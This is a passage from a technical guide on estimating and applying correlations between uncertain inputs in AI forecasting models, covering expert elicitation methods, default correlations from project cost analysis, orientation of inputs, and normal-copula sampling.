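If several estimates use the same data, the analyst should refit all of them to the same resampled data. For METR's time horizons, this would mean using the same resampled tasks for every AI model. For yearly series, the analyst can resample blocks of consecutive years to keep some of the link between one year and the next. Resampling adds no information, and a bootstrap from ten observations will often give ranges that are too narrow.

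### Four questions for an expert

A forecaster without usable data can ask an expert for the correlation directly, or ask an easier question and convert the answer to one. The table below shows four possible questions about two inputs from the previous section, yearly growth in training compute (median 4.1×) and in algorithmic efficiency (median 3.3×). All the answers imply the same correlation if the inputs have a normal copula, meaning that they depend on each other in the same way as jointly normal variables, whatever their marginal distributions.

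| What the question asks for | Wording | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | How strongly are the two growth rates correlated? | 0.59 |
| Conditional median | If compute grows 6× a year, your 90th percentile, what is your new median for efficiency? | 4.5× |
| Joint probability | What is the chance that both exceed their medians? | 35% |
| Conditional exceedance probability | If compute growth exceeds its median, what is the chance that efficiency growth does too? | 70% |

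To convert the conditional median into a correlation, the analyst measures how far each value lies from the mean of its own marginal distribution. On the logarithmic scale, compute growth of 6× is 1.28 standard deviations above its mean, and efficiency growth of 4.5× is 0.76 standard deviations above its mean. The correlation is 0.76/1.28, or 0.59.

Clemen and Reilly (1999), in *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis*, use a version with percentiles. They tell the expert that a man's height is at the 70th percentile and ask for the expected percentile of his weight. That percentile is 50 plus Spearman's correlation times the given percentile's distance from 50, so an answer of 60 implies a correlation of 0.5. An answer above 70 would imply a correlation above 1, which is impossible, so experts need to understand that the best guess for the second quantity is normally less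 extreme than the value given for the first.

The two probability questions have a common formula, which comes from the geometry of a circle. Let X and E be independent standard normal variables and let

Y = r·X + √(1 − r²)·E.

Then Y is also standard normal and has correlation r with X. If the analyst plots X against E, the points spread equally in every direction from the centre. The points for which X and Y are both above zero, their medians, fill a wedge with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r). Dividing by the full circle, 2π, gives the probability p that both exceed their medians:

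p = 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π), and therefore r = sin(2π(p − 1/4)).

If an expert says that Y exceeds its median in 70% of the cases where X exceeds its own, then p is half of 70%, or 0.35, because X exceeds its median half the time. The correlation is then sin(0.2π), or 0.59. The following table gives other values, with Spearman's correlation for software that requires it.

| Y exceeds its median, given that X does | Both exceed their medians | Correlation r | Spearman's correlation |
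|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | −0.31 | −0.30 |
| 50% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 30% | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 70% | 35% | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 80% | 40% | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 45% | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Small changes in the answer matter. If the expert had said 65% or 75%, the correlation would have been 0.45 or 0.71.

A question about medians gives no direct information about extremes. With a normal copula and a correlation of 0.59, if X is in its top tenth, there is a 38% chance that Y is in its top tenth too. An expert who puts that chance at 60% expects a stronger link between extremes than this copula allows. Forecasters who care about very early or very late AI should therefore ask the exceedance question at the 90th percentile as well as at the median.

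### Which questions people answer well

In 1997, Clemen and Reilly asked 58 business students about three pairs of monthly stock returns. Each student estimated the correlation directly, gave a conditional percentile, and gave a concordance probability, which is the chance that, of two randomly chosen months, the one with the higher return on the first stock also has the higher return on the second. The students saw the distribution of each stock's returns but no joint plot of any pair.

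| Pair | Actual correlation | Average answer, by method | Average error, by method |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 and Dow Jones | 0.95 | 0.77 to 0.81 | 0.18 to 0.22 |
| Chrysler and a car-industry index | 0.74 | 0.61 to 0.66 | 0.20 to 0.26 |
| Chrysler and Eli Lilly | 0.17 | 0.09 to 0.25 | 0.31 to 0.32 |

All three methods had an average error of about 0.25, and the students found the direct question slightly easier. They ranked the pairs correctly on average but underestimated the two strong correlations. Their error for Chrysler and Eli Lilly was about what one would expect from a correlation calculated from eight pairs of data. If judgments about AI are similarly accurate, a forecaster with ten pairs of past errors has little reason to rely on either data or judgment alone and could average the two estimates.

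*Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared six methods of eliciting correlations in two experiments. Asking people directly for the correlation gave the most accurate answers, and they judged this method the least difficult. Training in a method and experience with the quantities helped somewhat. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review, adds that the participants were MBA students with basic statistical training, who judged relationships such as those between height and weight or between stocks and their indices. Asking for conditional probabilities ranked fourth for accuracy, while asking for joint probabilities ranked last and often produced answers that implied impossible correlations. A seven-point verbal scale, from a very strong negative to a very strong positive relationship, did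 well. The analyst converts a score S on that scale to a correlation of (S − 4)/3.

Other experiments in the review qualify this result. Revie, Bedford and Walls (2010) compared five techniques on pairs such as male and female life expectancy. Participants did best when told the exact value of one quantity and asked for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the other. This technique is close to the conditional-median question, and it produced no incoherent answers. Participants did worst when asked how much learning one quantity would reduce uncertainty about the other, and often answered as if positively correlated quantities had no correlation or a negative one.

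Morales-Nápoles, Hanea and Worm (2014), in *Experimental results about the assessments of conditional rank correlations by experts*, tested harder cases by asking fourteen researchers and graduate students to estimate how emissions from five groups of power stations related to air pollution at one site in Alabama. One group of seven answered exceedance questions with up to five conditions at once, while the other gave one correlation directly and the rest as ratios to it. In the model fitted to the real data, the average error was 0.43 for exceedance questions and 0.23 for correlations and ratios. The groups then swapped methods for a second model, in which the experimenters had altered the correlations and made one negative. The average error was then 0.49 for exceedance questions and 0.46 for correlations and ratios. The advantage of using correlations and ratios nearly disappeared when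 the relationships no longer made physical sense, which suggests that people were partly relying on what they knew about the world.

Morales-Nápoles and colleagues also found that the participants who were best at giving ranges for single quantities were not necessarily good at judging dependence. A forecaster with an excellent record of predicting the dates of AI developments may therefore be no better than others at judging how those dates relate to each other.

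People may judge dependence by how often two quantities move in the same direction rather than by their correlation. Ungeheuer and Weber (2021), in *The Perception of Dependence, Investment Decisions, and Stock Prices*, found that investors in experiments diversified more when two stocks moved in the same direction less often, even if the correlation was higher because the stocks shared extreme movements. This favours asking experts for the chance that two inputs land on the same side of their medians, but it suggests that people will overlook dependence between extremes unless asked about it.

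Graphical questions may help people without statistical training estimate correlations. *A Bayesian cognition approach for belief updating of correlation judgement* (2020) tested a visual method, Line + Cone, that records both the relationship a person thinks most likely and their uncertainty about it. For four of five pairs of variables, people's answers correlated significantly but modestly (0.26 to 0.45) with those from a slower method that inferred their beliefs from many choices. This agreement doesn't show that either method is accurate.

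Werner and colleagues found 53 case studies in which analysts had asked experts about dependence. The analysts most commonly asked for conditional probabilities, because these often go straight into a model such as a Bayesian network. Experiments support asking for correlations directly, but they mostly used simple, familiar pairs of variables, so their results may not carry over to AI takeoffs, with which nobody has long experience. It makes sense to ask a forecaster with statistical training for a direct correlation, then check it against a conditional median in ordinary units. Winkler and Clemen (2004) found that averaging several methods, several experts, or both can improve accuracy, though each addition helps less than the one before.

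How much the remaining error matters depends on the model. Clemen and Reilly built an example model of an airline deciding whether to buy a plane. They changed each of its four non-zero correlations by −0.25, 0 or +0.25, in every feasible combination. The standard deviation of profit stayed within 13% of its original value in half of the 76 cases, and within 22% in 80% of them. Ignoring the correlations made the standard deviation 17% too large. Judgments with errors of the usual size would thus give a more accurate standard deviation than assuming independence in more than half of these cases, but not all.

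### The Sheffield framework

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) provides templates and software for turning expert judgments into probability distributions. *Eliciting judgements about dependent quantities of interest* (Holzhauer, Hampson and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways SHELF handles dependence.

In the copula method, the experts first settle the marginal distribution of each quantity. For each pair, they then give the probability that both quantities will fall on the same side of their medians. Oakley (2024), in *Eliciting Dependent Distributions using Multivariate Normal Copulas*, illustrates this with the proportions of patients who will drop out of a trial at two centres. The expert's medians are 15% and 20%, and the expert gives an 80% chance that the proportions will be both above or both below their medians. This gives a correlation of 0.81, and the software can plot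 a sample from the joint distribution so the expert can check whether it looks right.

The 80% here includes the cases in which both are low, so it is twice the p in the formula above. An analyst who confuses the two probabilities can reverse the sign of the correlation. If an expert puts the chance that both exceed their medians at 35%, the correlation is 0.59, but entering 0.35 as the probability that both fall on the same side of their medians gives −0.45.

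Oakley does not recommend the method for more than three quantities. Even with three, an expert's answers can contradict each other. If the same-side probabilities are 0.8 for the first and second quantities and 0.7 for the first and third, the probability for the second and third must lie between 0.5 and 0.9. If the expert answers 0.1, the resulting set of correlations is impossible, and the analyst must either ask the expert to revise the answers or correct the correlations mathematically.

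In the extension method, experts give a distribution for one quantity and then distributions for another at several values of the first. For AI, they might give a distribution for compute growth, then one for algorithmic progress if compute grows 2×, 4× or 6× a year. This takes longer than asking for one probability, but it can capture a nonlinear relationship, such as algorithmic progress that slows sharply when compute is scarce and barely speeds up when it is plentiful. The first quantity can also be replaced by an event, such as an investment slump, and the overall distribution of the second quantity may then have two peaks.

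Holzhauer and colleagues used these approaches in a workshop on an asthma drug before the final trials had finished. The experts' judgments agreed well with the trial results, which is encouraging for the framework as a whole. However, a single drug programme provides only one outcome, which cannot show whether the experts judged the dependence correctly.

Similar questions have worked in other fields. In *Elicitation of Rank Correlations with Probabilities of Concordance*, a study of building maintenance, experts found questions about two randomly chosen buildings accessible, although some struggled when the question didn't specify other relevant facts, such as the buildings' ages. Comparing two random cases suits buildings better than AI because there is no population of AI takeoffs to draw from. Clemen and Reilly raise the same objection for one-time events such as the extinction of a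 species. Questions about medians avoid the problem because they concern a single future.

### Deriving a correlation from listed causes

An expert who cannot judge a correlation may still be able to list what would cause each quantity to go wrong. Greenberg's common-risk-factor method turns such lists into a number in seven steps:

1. List the risk factors that could affect either activity.
2. Estimate each factor's share, L, of the maximum delay to each activity.
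3. Convert each share to L² + 2L(1 − L), the chance that two random points between 0 and 1 lie within L of each other.
4. For each factor, divide the smaller converted value by the larger.
5. Give each factor a weight equal to its larger value divided by the sum of all the larger values.
6. Multiply each ratio by its weight.
7. Add up the results.

Greenberg's example compares delays on a journey by car with delays on a journey by bus and metro. Road construction accounts for 50% of the possible delay by car and 20% by public transport. These percentages convert to 0.75 and 0.36, which have a ratio of 0.48. Weather and departure time also affect both journeys, while late buses and trains affect only the public transport journey. The total is 0.26, and Greenberg concludes that an analyst's guess of 0.50 for the correlation was not reasonable.

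That conclusion is too strong, because the steps do not follow from the definition of correlation. Suppose instead that each cause is a single random quantity that delays both journeys in proportion to the stated shares, and that the causes are independent and equally variable. If a_k and b_k are the shares of cause k in the two delays, the correlation is

Σ a_k·b_k / √(Σ a_k² × Σ b_k²),

which is 0.33 for the same shares. Greenberg acknowledges that the method tends to give low values. It also cannot yet produce negative correlations, and the answer depends on how complete the list is. In a second version of the example, with accidents added and the shares revised, the result rises to 0.47. The list of causes is useful, but a forecaster would do better to put the shares into the formula above or into a model with shared drivers.

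Van Dorp (2003), in *Statistical Dependence Through Common Risk Factors*, uses a question that suits the one-factor model. According to Werner and colleagues, the expert first gives a range for the length of a task, then says how wide the range would be, on average, if the expert knew the state of the shared factor. With normally distributed inputs, knowing the factor multiplies the width of the range by √(1 − a²), where a is the loading. If knowing future investment would halve the range for compute growth, the loading is 0.87. If it would narrow the range for staff growth by a fifth, the loading is 0.6, and the correlation between the two inputs is 0.52. However, the worst technique in the experiment by Revie, Bedford and Walls also relied on people judging a reduction in uncertainty.

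Experts can also estimate how likely two inputs are to be extreme together by listing possible causes. Werner and colleagues report a method by Arbenz and Canestraro (2012) in which experts name the events that could make X extreme, then judge how likely each event is if X is extreme and how likely each is to make Y extreme too. Suppose compute growth is in its slowest tenth, and the cause is equally likely to be an investment collapse or a chip-supply crisis. If algorithmic progress has a 60% chance of falling in its own slowest tenth after a collapse and a 30% chance after a crisis, its overall chance of doing so is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 45%. The actuaries who tried the method found it easy.

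### Conditional questions for AI forecasters

Suppose a forecaster gives separate distributions for the date AI research is automated and the length of takeoff, with medians of 2034 and two years. An analyst can estimate the dependence between them by asking one more question: "If AI research is automated before 2034, what is the chance that takeoff lasts less than two years?" An answer of 65% gives a correlation of 0.45 between the date and the length of takeoff, so early automation tends to go with a short takeoff.

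The analyst can check the answer in two ways. If automation comes after 2034, the probability of a takeoff under two years must be 35%, because the two conditional probabilities must average 50%. If takeoff lasts less than two years, the probability that automation came before 2034 must also be 65%. A forecaster who gives other answers should revise either the medians or the conditional probabilities.

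The sign of the correlation between arrival date and takeoff length is open to dispute. Early arrival suggests that AI progress is easier than expected, which points to a short takeoff. But late arrival would leave more time to build computing hardware, which AI systems could use to improve quickly once they could do research. Asking forecasters for their reasons as well as a number shows which of these arguments they are relying on.

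The wording of a conditional question should make clear that the condition is new information about the world. If forecasters imagine only the date of automation changing, they will not account for what early automation implies about the difficulty of AI research. A better question begins, "Suppose you learn that AI research was automated in 2030."

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has asked questions in this form as "conditional pairs", in which forecasters give one probability if an event happens and another if it does not. These questions usually use fixed thresholds rather than each forecaster's medians, but the analyst can still find the correlation numerically. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of automation before 2030 and a 25% chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, but raises the second to 40% if automation comes before 2030. The probability of both is then 12%, compared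 with 7.5% under independence, and a normal copula gives 12% when its correlation is 0.38. To be consistent with these figures, the forecaster's probability of a takeoff shorter than a year if automation does not come before 2030 should be 13%/70%, or about 19%.

A platform can score only the forecast in each pair whose condition comes true, so forecasters have less reason to think carefully about unlikely conditions. Conditions with a probability near one half give forecasters better incentives and also make the conversion to a correlation less sensitive to small errors. For rarer conditions, such as an investment collapse, asking a few forecasters to explain their answers will probably be more informative than collecting many quick answers.

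## Choosing a default correlation when evidence is missing

Eliciting a correlation takes time, so a forecaster will do it for only a few important pairs of inputs. Most other pairs will have neither data nor a considered judgment behind them. The forecaster can enter zero for these pairs or use a default correlation, which is a single value for every pair that lacks evidence. Project cost analysts have debated the right default for more than 25 years. Their proposed values range from 0.2 to 0.63, but all come from models that add up many costs, and few AI forecasts resemble those models.

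### Why cost analysts wanted a single number

A cost estimate for a satellite or a missile may add up a hundred uncertain items, which form 4,950 pairs, each needing a correlation. Harris, McRitchie and Smart (2023), in *One Number to Correlate Them All*, argue that most analysts have neither the time nor the knowledge to estimate so many. Data seldom help, because measuring how two costs move together requires past projects that recorded both, and these are rare, according to Druker (2008), in *A Non-Simulation Based Method for Inducing Pearson's Correlation Between Input Random Variables*.

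Zero is still a poor guess. *Critical Cost Issues for Ground Systems* (Book, 2004) explains why the costs of different parts of a space project tend to rise together. Fixing a radar problem often makes the power supply and the platform heavier and therefore more expensive. A delay in one item raises the cost of others because the project must keep paying people while they wait. If engineers find a satellite fault late, they often have to work around it with expensive changes to the ground software.

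The *Joint Cost Schedule Risk and Uncertainty Handbook* (2014), a guide for US defence agencies and NASA, has a simpler example. Suppose the cost of filling a car's tank is uncertain by 25%. An analyst could split the cost into two half-tanks, one bought in the morning and one in the afternoon at the same filling station, and treat the two costs as independent. The calculated uncertainty of the total would fall to 18%, although the analyst had learned nothing about the price of fuel.

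### Book's argument for 0.2

Suppose that n items have equal standard deviations and every pair has correlation r. By the variance formula, the standard deviation of the total is

S(r) = √(1 + (n − 1)·r)

times what separate draws would give. An analyst who assumes zero therefore understates it by 1 − 1/S(r), as the following table shows.

| True correlation | 10 items | 30 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
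| 0.1 | 27% | 49% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 62% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 75% | 86% |
| 1 | 68% | 82% | 90% |

In 1999, Stephen Book plotted how much assuming zero correlation understates the standard deviation of a total, depending on the true correlation. The curves rise steeply until the true correlation reaches about 0.2, then flatten. Smart (2013), in *Robust Default Correlation for Cost Risk Analysis*, reports that Book recommended 0.2 as a default for this reason. With 100 items, assuming zero understates the standard deviation by 78% if the true correlation is 0.2 and by 90% if it is 1.

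The argument is good evidence against a default of zero but weak evidence for 0.2, because the position of the bend depends on the number of items. With 1,000 items, assuming zero understates the standard deviation by 86% when the true correlation is only 0.05. With three items, the understatement rises gradually from 15% at a correlation of 0.2 to 42% at 1, with no obvious bend. The curve also shows only the error from assuming zero. As Smart points out, an analyst who assumes 0.2 for 100 items when the true correlation is 0.6 still understates the standard deviation by about 40%.

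### Minimising the expected error

Smart looked instead for the value that would be least wrong on average. Let a be the correlation the analyst assumes and r the true one. Smart supposes that the analyst knows only that r is between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and first measures the error as a share of the correct standard deviation:

error = |S(a) − S(r)| / S(r).

Raising a slightly increases the error if the truth is below a and reduces it if the truth is above. In both cases the change is proportional to 1/S(r). The expected error is smallest where the two effects balance:

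∫₀ᵃ dr/S(r) = ∫ₐ¹ dr/S(r).

The integral of 1/S(r) is 2·S(r)/(n − 1), and S(r) runs from 1 when r is 0 to √n when r is 1. The condition therefore reduces to S(a) − 1 = √n − S(a), which gives S(a) = (1 + √n)/2 and

a = (√n + 3) / (4·(√n + 1)).

For a very large number of items this approaches 0.25, close to Book's value.

Smart then repeated the calculation with the error as a share of the assumed standard deviation, S(a). The balance weights each possible true correlation, r, by S(r) instead of 1/S(r), and the solution is S(a)³ = (1 + n^(3/2))/2. For many items, a approaches (1/2)^(2/3), or 0.63. If the analyst minimises the expected size of the error without dividing it by a standard deviation, every possible true correlation has equal weight and the answer is the midpoint, 0.5.

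| Error as a share of | 10 items | 100 items | Very many items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct standard deviation | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Assumed standard deviation | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Neither (absolute gap) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The denominator matters because S(r) varies tenfold when there are 100 items. Assuming a correlation of 0.4 makes the standard deviation 6.4 times that of independent draws. If the true correlation is zero, the correct multiple is 1, and the overstatement is 537% of the correct value but only 84% of the assumed one. If the true correlation is 0.8, the correct multiple is 9.0, and the understatement is 29% of the correct value or 41% of the assumed one. When errors are divided by the correct value, a few true correlations near zero can dominate the average, so the best guess is low. Dividing by the assumed value caps overstatements at 100% but sets no fixed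 limit on understatements, which favours a high guess.

People can easily switch denominators without noticing when they calculate an underestimate. In one example in the joint handbook, a correlation of 0.3 among five items raises the standard deviation of their total from 73 to 107. The joint handbook gives the underestimate from ignoring this correlation as 46%, which is the gap divided by the incorrect figure, 73. Dividing by the correct figure, 107, gives an underestimate of 32%.

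Smart prefers to measure errors as a share of the assumed value, arguing that errors in either direction should carry similar penalties and that the true correlation is certainly not zero. Smart's figures for 100 items show how much including a true correlation of zero lowers the best default when errors are measured as a share of the correct value instead. With true correlations in steps of 0.1, an assumed correlation of 0.1 has the lowest average error. If the analyst rules out true correlations of exactly 0 and 1, the lowest average error is at 0.4.

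The default correlation depends as much on the assumed uniform distribution as on the denominator. If the true correlation could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6 instead, the three answers for very many items would fall from 0.25 to 0.15, from 0.63 to 0.38, and from 0.50 to 0.30.

A forecaster who wants a probability distribution for the total can avoid the choice of denominator altogether. The mean of a sum does not depend on r, so being unsure about r simply averages the possible variances:

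Var(total) = n·s²·(1 + (n − 1)·E[r]).

A forecaster who must pick a single value for the correlation r gets the right variance by using the mean of their probability distribution for r. That mean is 0.5 if they consider every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and lower if they have reason to think correlations are usually modest. The default then depends on evidence about correlations, not on how errors are scored.

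### The official values

US government guidance settled on a value near the lower end. The Air Force's 2007 handbook on cost risk made the default depend on the number of items, according to *Joint Cost Schedule Risk and Uncertainty Handbook* (2013), the Naval Center for Cost Analysis's slides introducing a replacement. That replacement, the joint handbook, has a flat default of 0.3. Its writers took the value from a 2012 handbook of the Missile Defense Agency, where Smart worked. They note that several sources suggest 0.25 and others 0.45, and that investigations of actual cost data support something closer to 0.3.

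Under the joint handbook's procedure, analysts first measure the correlations that the model's formulas already create. For each pair below 0.3, they then decide whether the two inputs should move together, and in which direction, rather than entering 0.3 everywhere. For pairs on which they have a rough opinion, the handbook's scale is 0.3 for a weak relationship, 0.5 for a medium one and 0.9 for a strong one, with matching negative values.

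GAO's 2020 cost guide repeats the 0.3 default, mentions 0.25, 0.45 and 0.63 as alternatives, and advises that a nominal correlation is better than none. CAPE, the Pentagon's cost assessment office, published the latest defence guidance, the *DoD Cost Estimating Guide*, in 2025. Its section on correlation gives no number and refers analysts to the 2014 handbook, so 0.3 remains the standard value. CAPE warns that leaving correlation out of a simulation can greatly understate total uncertainty. But it prefers a different method, in which analysts estimate how a particular event, such as a failed test, would affect the schedule and the cost.

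Default correlations vary more in commercial software. Harris and colleagues describe the SEER family of estimating tools, where the default is 0.6 in the hardware and software products and zero in the rest. SEER produces a correlation of 0.6 by giving every item the same percentile in 60% of the simulation passes and independent percentiles in the other 40%. If one item is in its top tenth, another then has a 64% chance of being in its own top tenth, compared with about 39% under a normal copula with the same correlation. How often extremes coincide therefore depends on how the software produces the correlation as well as on its value.

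The next table compares the candidate defaults for a sum of ten equally uncertain, normally distributed inputs. The last column gives the chance that the total exceeds a fixed threshold, which is two standard deviations above the mean if the inputs are independent.

| Default correlation | Standard deviation, relative to separate draws | Chance of passing the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2% |
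| 0.2 | 1.67 | 12% |
| 0.3 | 1.92 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 2.35 | 20% |
| 0.63 | 2.58 | 22% |

Raising the correlation from zero to 0.2 makes passing the threshold more than five times as likely, while raising it from 0.2 to 0.63 less than doubles the chance. So when all the inputs push the result in the same direction, using a nonzero default instead of zero changes such a probability by a larger factor than choosing among the usual values does.

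### Evidence from past projects

Little evidence supports these numbers. Smart describes the empirical support for 0.2 as limited, and Book acknowledges that correlations between cost items are difficult to estimate. GAO notes in its schedule guide that analysts often set correlations by judgment because they lack historical data.

Even when data exist, they may not show whether estimating errors are correlated. To assess a planned US Navy cruiser, Druker's team estimated correlations from the labor hours spent on each part of three earlier classes of warship. Bigger ships need more hours for almost every part, so these hours would be correlated even if every estimate had been perfect. The team planned to switch to records of estimated and actual hours, which show whether the errors move together. A study by Kyle Marquis in the March 2026 issue of a journal from ICEAA (2026), the cost estimators'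 professional association, examines how growth in the cost of system testing correlates with growth in other project costs.

Harris and colleagues nevertheless defend using one positive correlation for every pair of items. They write that at least 80% of projects across many industries run late, and that a delay during development raises the cost of every item. They conclude that all the items have some positive correlation and that a single value is a fair approximation to it. A single value also avoids sets of correlations that contradict each other, which software may repair by changing the entries substantially. A uniform positive correlation is always possible because it is equivalent to one shared driver with the same loading on every item. For a correlation of 0.3, that loading is √0.3, or about 0.55.

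The joint handbook also reports a test of how complete a set of correlations has to be. The test used a model of a missile programme with 115 of a possible 464 correlations entered. Adding 71 more changed the results by less than 1%, and filling in all of them changed the results by less than 3%. However, these comparisons were made between the 30th and 70th percentiles, where correlation has the least effect, so they provide little evidence about the tails. The model's formulas also already linked many of the costs.

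### Whether a default suits an AI model

A default correlation for project costs relies on two facts: every item adds to the total, and the main causes of error push the items in the same direction. If an AI model added ten equally uncertain inputs with a common cause, a correlation of 0.3 would raise its standard deviation by the same factor of 1.92. Most AI models have fewer influential inputs. With three summed inputs, the factor is 1.26. Smart's two formulas give defaults of 0.43 and 0.56 for three inputs, and the resulting standard deviations differ by only 7%.

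Correlation has even less effect when some inputs are much more uncertain than others. GAO's cost guide applies a correlation of 0.9 to related parts of the estimate for 32 unmanned aircraft. This raises the median cost from $2.611 billion to $2.612 billion and the 80th percentile by $24 million, or less than 1%. Part of the reason is that software, one of seven items, accounts for more than 90% of the variance when the items are independent. With GAO's ranges, a correlation of 0.9 between every pair of items would raise the standard deviation by about 40%, compared with 150% if all seven were equally uncertain. An AI forecast in which one input contributes most of the uncertainty will respond just as weakly to a default correlation, and the forecaster would do better to spend the time on estimating that input.

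The more serious problem is that AI forecasting models divide inputs as well as add them. By the sign rule, a positive correlation narrows the result when one input delays the milestone and the other brings it nearer, so a positive default meant to guard against overconfidence makes the forecast more confident in those cases. In the gap-and-growth model, a default correlation of 0.3 reduces the chance of arrival within five years from 17% to 13%.

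The result also depends on how the forecaster defines the inputs. The speed of progress can enter the model as a growth rate or as a doubling time, which contain the same information. A correlation of 0.3 between the gap and the speed input narrows the forecast if that input is the growth rate, but widens it if it is the doubling time. A default correlation applied without checking how the inputs are defined therefore has no consistent effect in such a model.

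### Orienting the inputs first

The forecaster can fix this by defining every input so that a higher value always means an earlier milestone, and then applying the default correlation.

1. Raise each input a little, keep the others fixed, and note whether the milestone comes sooner or later.
2. Reverse every input that delays it. The size of the gap becomes the smallness of the gap, and a doubling time becomes a growth rate.
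3. Apply the default to the oriented inputs.
4. Convert back to the original definitions. The correlation keeps its sign if the forecaster reversed both inputs of a pair or neither, and changes sign if only one was reversed.
5. Replace the default wherever there is evidence about a particular pair.

For rank correlations the change of sign is exact, because reversing an input reverses its order and does nothing else.

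In an earlier example with a median wait of eight years, an increase of one standard deviation in the gap raises the logarithm of the waiting time by 0.4, while the same increase in hardware growth lowers it by 0.2 and in algorithmic growth by 0.25. Because the gap is the only input that delays the milestone, its correlation with each kind of growth is −0.3 after orientation, while the correlation between the two kinds of growth stays at +0.3.

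| Treatment | Log standard deviation | 80% interval | Within 5 years | More than 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 on the inputs as defined | 0.43 | 4.6 to 13.9 years | 14% | 1.6% |
| Separate draws | 0.51 | 4.1 to 15.4 years | 18% | 3.7% |
| 0.3 on the oriented inputs | 0.63 | 3.6 to 18.0 years | 23% | 7.4% |

Orientation makes the default correlation consistent, but the default is correct only if some general factor makes AI progress easier or harder than expected in every respect at once. Investment could plausibly be that factor for growth in hardware, staff and algorithms, but it is a much less plausible reason for the gap to be small.

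For some pairs of inputs in AI models, a default correlation of +0.3 is worse than zero. In the split of past progress based on the LLaMA models, compute and algorithms both bring the milestone nearer, yet the estimates of their contributions had a correlation of about −0.7. Drawing the two independently already nearly doubles the standard deviation of the total, to about 0.105, and a default of +0.3 raises it to 0.119. NCCA makes the same exception in cost analysis. It advises analysts who put separate uncertainty on the cost of the first unit and on the rate at which later units get cheaper to consider a high negative correlation between the two, since together they describe a single curve.

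A default correlation can also change the mean of an AI forecast, although it cannot change the mean of a sum of costs. Suppose a milestone needs five separate advances, each with a mean date eight years away and a standard deviation of three years. If the dates are independent and normal, the last advance arrives after 11.5 years on average. A correlation of 0.3 brings this average forward only to 10.9 years, but it raises the chance that all five arrive within five years about 45-fold, from 0.01% to 0.45%. An estimate of the chance of such an early date therefore depends mostly on the default.

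Yes-or-no events need particular care because their probabilities limit how strongly they can be correlated. Druker shows that two events can have a correlation of 1 only if they are equally likely. For an event with a 10% chance and one with a 50% chance, the highest possible correlation is 0.33, reached when the rarer event never happens without the other. A default of 0.3 would therefore assume nearly the strongest dependence possible. If the rarer event had a 5% chance, the maximum would be 0.23 and the default would be impossible. Stating the probability of one event given the other is safer.

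AI forecasters have even fewer records of past estimates and outcomes than cost analysts do, so they have to base the default on a rough guess about the unexamined pairs. Suppose a forecaster guesses that 60% of the oriented pairs share a driver that gives a correlation of about 0.4, 30% are unrelated, and 10% compete for a resource and have a correlation of −0.3. The average is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.21. For a sum of equally uncertain inputs, the variance depends on the correlations only through their average, so using 0.2 for every pair would give nearly the same variance as using the separate values. If the model already includes an explicit investment driver, that driver explains the correlation in most of the 60%, and the default for the remaining correlation should be close to zero.

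## Drawing correlated inputs with rank methods and copulas

Once every pair of inputs has a correlation, whether from evidence or a default, the simulation has to draw inputs with those correlations and should leave each input's marginal distribution unchanged. A copula does both by linking the inputs' percentiles instead of their values. Rank methods achieve nearly the same result by rearranging existing draws.

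### Sklar's theorem

Every value of an input has a percentile in that input's distribution. For example, compute growth of 6× a year was at the 90th percentile in an earlier example. A copula is a joint distribution of such percentiles, each of which is uniform between 0 and 1 when taken alone. According to Sklar's theorem, from 1959, every joint distribution combines its marginal distributions with a copula. For two inputs,

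H(x, y) = C(F(x), G(y)).

As before, F and G are the marginal distributions of the two inputs, H is their joint distribution, and C is the copula that links them. If both marginals are continuous, each joint distribution has only one copula. Any copula combined with any marginals gives a valid joint distribution, so a forecaster can choose the marginals first and the dependence afterwards.

For independent inputs, C(u, v) is u × v. The value C(0.5, 0.5) is the chance that both inputs fall below their medians. It is 0.25 for independent inputs, 0.33 for a normal copula with a correlation of 0.5, and 0.5 for inputs that always have the same percentile. Taking logarithms or changing units does not affect the copula, because neither changes a percentile.

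Clemen and Reilly recommend copulas in decision analysis because they need fewer judgments than a full set of conditional distributions. With four inputs at three possible levels each, an expert would have to give 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 conditional distributions, while a normal copula needs four marginals and six correlations. Clemen and Reilly still prefer conditional distributions when the expert is reasoning from causes, especially if each input has only a few possible values.

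Their airline model also shows how much correlations can change the results even when the marginals stay the same. They fixed all four marginals and searched for the correlation matrices that gave the most extreme results. The standard deviation of profit ranged from about $9,500 to $45,200, and expected profit from about $6,600 to $22,000. The search was not exhaustive, so the true ranges may be wider.

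### Drawing from a normal copula

A normal copula gives inputs the dependence of jointly normal variables, and a simulation draws from it in five steps:

1. Put the correlations in a matrix, R, with 1s on the diagonal.
2. Find the Cholesky factor of R. This is the matrix L that has only zeros above the diagonal and gives R when multiplied by its own transpose.
3. Draw an independent standard normal number for each input and multiply the list of numbers by L. The results are correlated normals.
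4. Convert each correlated normal to a percentile with the standard normal cumulative distribution, Φ.
5. Convert each percentile to a value with the inverse of that input's marginal distribution.

For two inputs, the rows of L are (1, 0) and (r, √(1 − r²)). The first correlated normal is the first random number, Z₁, and the second is r·Z₁ + √(1 − r²)·Z₂.

Suppose yearly growth in training compute is lognormal with a median of 4.1× and a log standard deviation of 0.3, and yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency is triangular from 2× to 6× with a peak at 3×. The forecaster wants a Spearman correlation of 0.5, which requires r = 0.518. If the random numbers are 1.20 and −0.40, the second correlated normal is 0.518 × 1.20 − 0.856 × 0.40, or 0.28.

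| Step | Compute growth | Efficiency growth |
|---|---|---|
| Independent normals | 1.20 | −0.40 |
| Correlated normals | 1.20 | 0.28 |
| Percentile | 88.5 | 61.0 |
| Value | 5.9× | 3.8× |

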